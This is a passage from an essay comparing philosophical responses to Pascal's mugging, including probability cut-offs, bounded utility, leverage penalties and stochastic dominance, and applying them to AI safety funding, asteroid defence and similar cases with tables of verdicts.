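*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) gives an example of what can happen without a rule against muggings. Satan offers Pascal a coin flip. If it lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, where a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10^100. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will be tortured for fifty years, and then Satan will return with the same offer. The coin is so biased that even if Pascal and his descendants accept all 20 million offers, the chance of getting heads once is one in a googolplex.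 The number of planets is large enough that Pascal accepts anyway, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. The long-run defence of expected value fails here, because refusing is almost certain to turn out better.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

Under threshold discounting, people treat any probability below some cut-off as zero and use expected value for the rest. They give the mugger nothing, because any payoff multiplied by zero is zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St. Petersburg game, proposed this rule in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019 under the name Nicolausian discounting.

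Choosing the cut-off is difficult. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, which such men don't normally worry about. Monton's figure is 1 in 2 quadrillion, about the chance that a fair coin lands heads 51 times in a row. That is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's.

Yudkowsky's 1 in 10,000 was about life plans, and he has also said that he is usually content to ignore a one-off chance of 0.1 percent. Lewis's one in a million is the level at or above which he thinks nobody should call a risk Pascalian, because people routinely take precautions against such risks. He thought one in 10 billion might reasonably count as Pascalian and left open where the boundary lies. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* offers a practical reason for putting the boundary somewhere in this range: people who have learned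 to think with numbers can cope with 1 in 10,000, but they mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion.

The table applies three of these figures as cut-offs, including Lewis's for comparison. Lewis roughly estimated the figure for crossing a road from British injury statistics.

| Decision | Chance of making the difference | Ignored at 1 in 10,000? | Ignored at 1 in a million? | Ignored at 1 in 2 quadrillion? |
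|---|---|---|---|---|
| One career in AI safety (Wiblin's example) | 1 in 16,700 | yes | no | no |
| $1 billion of AI safety work (Kosonen's estimate) | 1 in 100,000 | yes | no | no |
| Looking before crossing a road once | 1 in 125,000 | yes | no | no |
| Removing the risk of a dinosaur-killing asteroid for a century | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | yes | yes, or borderline | no |
| One pre-flight briefing | less than 1 in a million | yes | yes | no |
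| One vote for president | 1 in 60 million | yes | yes | no |
| The pint in Balfour's pub | 1 in a quadrillion | yes | yes | no |
| Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | yes | yes | yes |
| Bostrom's smallest reduction in existential risk | 1 in 10^20 | yes | yes | yes |

On these estimates, AI safety work has better odds than asteroid defence, so any single probability cut-off that excludes AI safety work also excludes asteroid defence. Buffon's figure excludes both, and it also excludes looking before crossing the road.

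A critic could change the order by arguing that AI safety work achieves much less than Wiblin and Kosonen suppose. If the danger is at most LeCun's 0.01 percent and a programme would remove a thousandth of it, the chance of making the difference is at most one in 10 million, the same as the lower asteroid figure. But the critic's case would then depend on that estimate, and the cut-off would add nothing to it.

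Monton's figure is so low that it excludes Bostrom's mugger by only a factor of five and doesn't exclude Balfour's.

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (Sotala 2015) tried to derive a probability cut-off from the number of deals a person could accept in a lifetime. Someone who accepted one mugging per second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals. If each had one chance in 10^21 of succeeding, the chance of even one success would be about two in a trillion. Sotala therefore suggested ignoring a probability if a lifetime of similar deals would bring fewer than one success on average.

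He saw that under this rule people shouldn't wear seat belts, since most will never need one. Lowering the limit to a hundredth of a success might avoid this, but that number is as arbitrary as Buffon's. The rule also creates a sudden jump. For someone who lives 80 years, a disaster that strikes every 80.01 years on average doesn't matter, while one that strikes every 79.99 years could dominate every decision. One reader said he would make a fortune from the rule's followers by running an "Inverse Lottery". He would pay 10,000 people $1 each to take a ticket, and one of them, chosen at random, would then owe him $20,000. Anyone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance would want a ticket, even though each one loses a dollar on average.

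Kosonen's *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024) objects more generally that a trader can take money from people who discount small probabilities and give them nothing in return. This is possible because they violate Independence, which implies that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a 10 percent chance of X to a 10 percent chance of Y. Suppose you ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000. A ticket with a 1 in 5,000 chance of $1 million has an expected value of $200, so you prefer it to $100. But a 10 percent chance of the ticket is only a 1 in 50,000 chance of the million, which you ignore, so you prefer a 10 percent chance of $100.

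Now suppose you already have that 10 percent chance of $100. A trader announces that if you win, he will offer you the ticket in exchange for the money. You know you would accept, so you really have a 1 in 50,000 chance of $1 million, which you consider worthless today. You therefore pay him $1 to withdraw his offer, although you could have kept your chance of $100 for free by refusing the exchange later.

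You could avoid the fee by resolving now to refuse the ticket and sticking to that, even though you will want it later. Kosonen considers several ways out and concludes that the problem still makes discounting less plausible. Discounting also violates a principle called Continuity. A ticket whose chance of winning is exactly at the cut-off may be worth a great deal, but adding a one in a trillion chance that it is forged makes it worthless.

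Even a defensible cut-off might leave the far future in the calculation. According to the EA Forum's *Summary*, Kosonen used the example of the many cheap asteroid defences to make this point.

One reply to MattAlexander proposed a rule from gambling, the Kelly criterion, instead of a cut-off. This rule makes a gambler's wealth grow fastest over many bets. If a bet pays k times the stake with probability p and otherwise loses the stake, the rule is to stake a fraction p − (1 − p)/k of one's wealth. This fraction never exceeds p, however large k is. Someone with $100,000 who thinks the mugger has a one-in-a-trillion chance of paying should therefore stake at most a ten-millionth of a dollar.

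Another commenter pointed out that this works for promises but not for threats. Suppose the mugger demands 90 percent of your wealth and says that otherwise he will take all but a googolplexth of it. The Kelly criterion maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so it recommends paying even if the chance that he will carry out the threat is one in a trillion. Weitzman's utility function gave so much weight to tiny chances of economic collapse for the same reason.

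### Putting a ceiling on value

Bounded utility can deal with both promises and threats, because it gives value a ceiling and a floor. Here is a simple function for the value of saving n lives:

V(n) = n / (1 + n/10^12)

When n is far below a trillion, the denominator is close to 1, so V is almost equal to n. As n grows, V approaches a trillion but never reaches it.

| Lives saved | Value |
|---|---|
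| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 8.3 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 1 trillion | 500 billion |
| 10^16 | 999.9 billion |
| 10^52 | just under 1 trillion |
| 3^^^^3 | just under 1 trillion |

If the victim gives the 2007 mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, a ceiling of 10^12 lives makes paying worth less than 10^12 × 10^−16, or 0.0001 of a life, however many arrows the mugger adds. Five dollars' worth of bed nets saves 0.0025 of a life at $2,000 per death prevented, so the nets are the better purchase. But if the victim gave the mugger one chance in a trillion, paying would be worth almost a whole life. The ceiling prevents the mugging only if it is low enough for the victim's probability, and MattAlexander notes that it is unclear where the ceiling should be.

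This ceiling affects the two arguments for AI safety very differently. In Gowers's calculation, lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is still worth about 8.2 million lives. Bostrom's larger calculation multiplies a 1 percent chance of 10^52 future lives by a risk reduction of 10^−20, and its result falls from 10^30 lives to 10^−10 of a life. Asteroid defence keeps nearly all its value. The future can still be worth up to about 120 times as much as everyone now alive, but it no longer outweighs everything else.

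Insect suffering isn't excluded either. If the floor is as far from zero as the ceiling, a 10 percent chance of suffering close to the floor is as bad as losing about 100 billion lives.

A ceiling changes only how people choose between gambles. When outcomes are certain, they still prefer to save more lives. A commenter on Sotala's post worried that someone near the ceiling might save 1,000,000 people and collect a dollar instead of saving 1,000,001. Another replied that compressing an unlimited scale keeps all the outcomes in the same order, so saving the extra person still comes first.

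The drawback becomes clear in very large populations. If the function measures the value of a whole world by its number of inhabitants, a world of 10^16 people is already within 0.01 percent of the ceiling. Saving a million of them would count for only a hundredth as much as saving one person in an almost empty world, although each of the million has as much to lose as anyone else. People would also need to know how many others exist or have existed, including the ancient Egyptians, before they could put a value on a life.

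Kosonen also proves that people who judge a world by its total well-being, and put a ceiling on the utility of that total, will sometimes choose prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose 10 trillion people can either each have one unit of well-being for certain, or all have three units or nothing depending on a single coin flip. The flip gives everyone 1.5 units on average. But under the function above, the certain option has a utility of 909 billion and the flip an expected utility of only 484 billion, because tripling the total adds little utility so close to the ceiling. The function therefore favours the option with lower expected well-being for everyone. Many people would hesitate to stake everybody's well-being on one coin anyway, so they may find this easier to accept than paying the mugger.

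### Penalising claims of great influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested adjusting the probabilities instead of the values. His idea, as Yudkowsky develops it in *Pascal's Muggle*, is that hardly anybody can be in a unique position to affect a huge number of others. If being solely responsible for an event means being one of at most ten people whose decisions caused it, then at most ten people can be solely responsible for the fate of 3^^^3 people. A random person's chance of being one of them is tiny. You should therefore apply a leverage penalty, which gives a claim that you can affect N people a probability of about 1/N before you look at any evidence.

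The size of the promise then cancels out, because N lives multiplied by a probability of 1/N is one life. But five dollars is still well worth paying to save one life in expectation. The victim could even offer a penny for a promise to save a five-hundredth as many people and still save one life in expectation, because the smaller promise is 500 times as likely to be true. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses, which lowers the probability further and should also stop expected values from growing without limit.

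He objects that the leverage penalty can make people ignore strong evidence. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. When the victim refuses, the mugger tears open the sky and shows an image of himself at a keyboard, with a button that will save them all. The victim still refuses, because he would need around a googol (10^100) bits of evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. That is far more than a human brain can take in, and it would always be more likely that his neurons were misfiring.

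A few days later, a colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. He rejects them too, because they imply our descendants could create a googolplex people, which would give everyone on Earth far too much influence. Yudkowsky calls such a person Pascal's Muggle, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books.

A victim who updates on the evidence behaves a little better. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, paying saves about a billion lives in expectation, so the victim hands over the five dollars while still practically certain that it will achieve nothing. Yudkowsky found this suspiciously clever. If the sky really opened, he would conclude that his original probability had been wrong, but he didn't think imagining this was a reason to change it beforehand. He considered the problem far from solved.

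Yudkowsky argues that ordinary evidence can overcome the leverage penalty on the astronomical argument for AI safety. He supposes that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then around 10^−68. Overcoming those odds takes 226 bits of evidence, the information in 226 coin flips, and he notes that the eyes send the brain about a megabit every second. Most of the improbability is in living on Earth at an early stage of its history, and a look around the room is enough to show that you do.

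That reply is sound if people in your position are as rare as they seem. If far more people have the same experiences inside simulations, your likely influence is smaller. Living on Earth is also no evidence that a particular safety project will work.

The penalty applies less clearly when the payoff goes to only a few people. Bostrom's Pascal would enjoy all the promised days himself, and Roko's basilisk threatens only those who have heard of it. Yudkowsky suggests counting points in a chain of causes instead of people, which might cover such cases.

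### Asking what supports the probability

The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on Lewis's post, proposed that a probability is Pascalian only if it is ridiculously tiny and not supported by good evidence. His first example was voting, which is equally worthwhile however large the electorate and however small the chance of deciding the result. If sound statistical models gave a new asteroid-tracking programme one chance in a trillion of averting extinction, he would accept the figure. A mugger's probability is different because the victim has more or less made it up, so it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

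Yudkowsky has drawn a similar line. If humanity's future were safe unless a certain person won the lottery, he wouldn't call it Pascalian to worry about the draw. He has also doubted that anyone can be 99.99 percent sure that 53 is prime, though he is much more certain that a stranger has no magic powers. The smallest probability a person can reasonably give a claim depends partly on the claim.

Chappell's test handles most cases well. Pilots, voters and astronomers pass because they can rely on records and tested models. The arguments about cryonics and insects pass because a probability of 5 or 10 percent isn't tiny, even if the evidence for it is weak. Bostrom's 10^−20 reduction in existential risk fails because it is both tiny and unsupported.

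The ordinary-risk argument for AI safety is harder to classify. On Kosonen's estimate, a $1,000 donation has a one in 100 billion chance of averting extinction, if every dollar contributes equally. Giving $1,000 towards Kaas's $100 million asteroid search has the same chance, if the search removes a one in a million risk. Astronomers can base their figure on craters and orbits, but nobody has comparable data for the AI figure. Chappell's rule could therefore reject the AI donation and keep the asteroid one, whereas a probability cut-off would have to treat them alike because their odds are equal.

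Lewis agreed that weak support matters, but thought it should lower a probability estimate rather than disqualify it. Someone who finds the danger from AI outlandish could cut her estimate by orders of magnitude, and should then take the result at face value. Even if she cuts it from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected loss is 8.3 million people alive today.

Lewis's approach seems better for choosing between real projects, because badly measured dangers can kill people too. MattAlexander compares a risk estimated at 5 percent, which might be anything from 0.5 to 50 percent, with a well-measured risk of 0.1 percent. A person who acted only on the well-measured figure would ignore a risk at least five times as large. But a discount can stop a mugger who is able to raise his offer only if it grows with the claim, as it does in Karnofsky's adjustment.

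### Opposite muggers, mistaken estimates and background uncertainty

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal tries to protect himself by lowering the probability he assigns to the mugger's promise in proportion to the number of days offered. The mugger replies that whenever he promises x days, 2^x of his friends will silently promise the same, so the expected value again grows without limit. Pascal could choose a steeper formula, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

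A stranger then points out that one of the friends might just as easily reward Pascal for refusing, so he can leave both possibilities out of his decision. The offer's tiny probability is not his reason for ignoring it. Small chances of harm from a car journey's emissions, an engine failure or an asteroid still count, because each is more likely to do harm than good. Hiller and Hasan add that someone with unlimited powers would be unlikely to ask for a wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger has no such powers.

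Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of answer in *Pascal's Muggle* because finite payoffs would have to cancel exactly, and the mugger's words would fit one story slightly better than the other. Hiller and Hasan think Pascal can't tell which side such a difference favours. That is a sensible reason for a person to walk away, but it doesn't show that the two sides are equal.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) considers whether Pascal could protect himself by planning for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers deserve a probability of 10^−16 and half deserve 10^−20, but Pascal guesses at random which kind he has met. Whatever he guesses, the correct average probability is about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger offers just enough to be worth 1.5 days by Pascal's guess, in exchange for a wallet worth one day.

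| Pascal's guess | Days offered | Real expected value | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 0.75 days | refuse |
| 10^−20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | about 7,500 days | accept |

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest, because a very low guess about a mugger's honesty is more likely to be too low. Russell's Pascal finds this bizarre. Correcting for error also doesn't solve the basic problem, since any correction is finite and a large enough promise can overcome it.

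Planning for mistakes is more useful for ordinary estimates. Someone whose estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low will be too high on average. For example, the average of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is 3.7 times the middle figure. Russell suggests that donors who compare bed nets with speculative projects should allow for such errors, though a surprisingly low estimate may need raising.

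*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) drops the requirement to maximise expected value. On its view, people must avoid an option only if another one stochastically dominates it, which is the test from the Egyptology argument that compares the chances of reaching each level of value. This seems to demand very little, because a long shot can't dominate a certain good taken by itself, since the certain good is more likely to achieve something. But anyone who cares about the total value in the world must add the payoff to the value of everything else that exists, which is very uncertain.

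Suppose this background uncertainty is spread over roughly a billion units of value. For a given level of total value in the world, a certain gain of one unit raises the chance of reaching it by about one in a billion. A 10 percent chance of 20 units raises that chance by about two in a billion. If the background uncertainty has the right shape, this gamble gives a higher chance of reaching every level, so she must prefer it to the certain gain. The mugger's offer has one chance in 10 quadrillion of being honest, so it can't raise the chance of reaching any level by more than that, however much he promises. She is therefore free to refuse.

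The dividing line is therefore a probability roughly equal to the value of the safe option divided by the spread of the uncertainty. MattAlexander reports that Tarsney has suggested about one in a billion for practical purposes, but the line changes with both quantities. If the safe option is to save 500,000 people with bed nets, the uncertainty must be spread over 500 trillion lives to keep the line at one in a billion. Below the line, people may refuse a gamble but don't have to. The argument doesn't help donors who care about the difference they personally make rather than the total.

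### The rules side by side

In the table, "rejects" means that a rule excludes the case. "Keeps" means that the rule leaves the case to an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, where the costs may still outweigh the benefits. "Depends" means that the verdict rests on disputed or missing inputs. The mugger wants five dollars and has one chance in 10 quadrillion of being honest. The ordinary AI argument is for a large research programme, and the astronomical one is for Bostrom's reduction of 10^−20 in existential risk.

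| Rule | Mugger | Roko's basilisk | Cryonics | Insects | Asteroid defence | AI: ordinary risk | AI: astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 1 in 10,000 | rejects | depends | keeps | keeps | rejects | depends | rejects |
| Cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion | rejects | depends | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps | rejects |
| Ceiling of a trillion lives | rejects | depends | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps | rejects |
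| Leverage and complexity penalties | rejects | depends | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps | depends |
| Firm support for tiny probabilities | rejects | rejects | keeps | keeps | keeps | depends | rejects |
| Correcting weak estimates | depends | depends | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps | depends |
| Many muggers | rejects | rejects | keeps | keeps | keeps | depends | depends |
| Stochastic dominance, with the line at one in a billion | may refuse | depends | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps | may refuse |

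The basilisk gets so many uncertain verdicts because most of these rules require a probability, and nobody has a basis for one. The two rules that clearly reject it depend on what evidence supports the threat or on whether an opposite threat is just as likely.

None of the rules rejects both the mugger and the ordinary AI argument while keeping asteroid defence, unless the critic adds a claim about AI. Chappell's test gives that result if the safety programme's chance of making the difference is tiny as well as poorly supported. The many-muggers rule gives it if we have no good reason to expect safety work to lower the risk more than it raises it. Either claim could be true, but a critic would need evidence about AI and about what safety researchers achieve to establish it.
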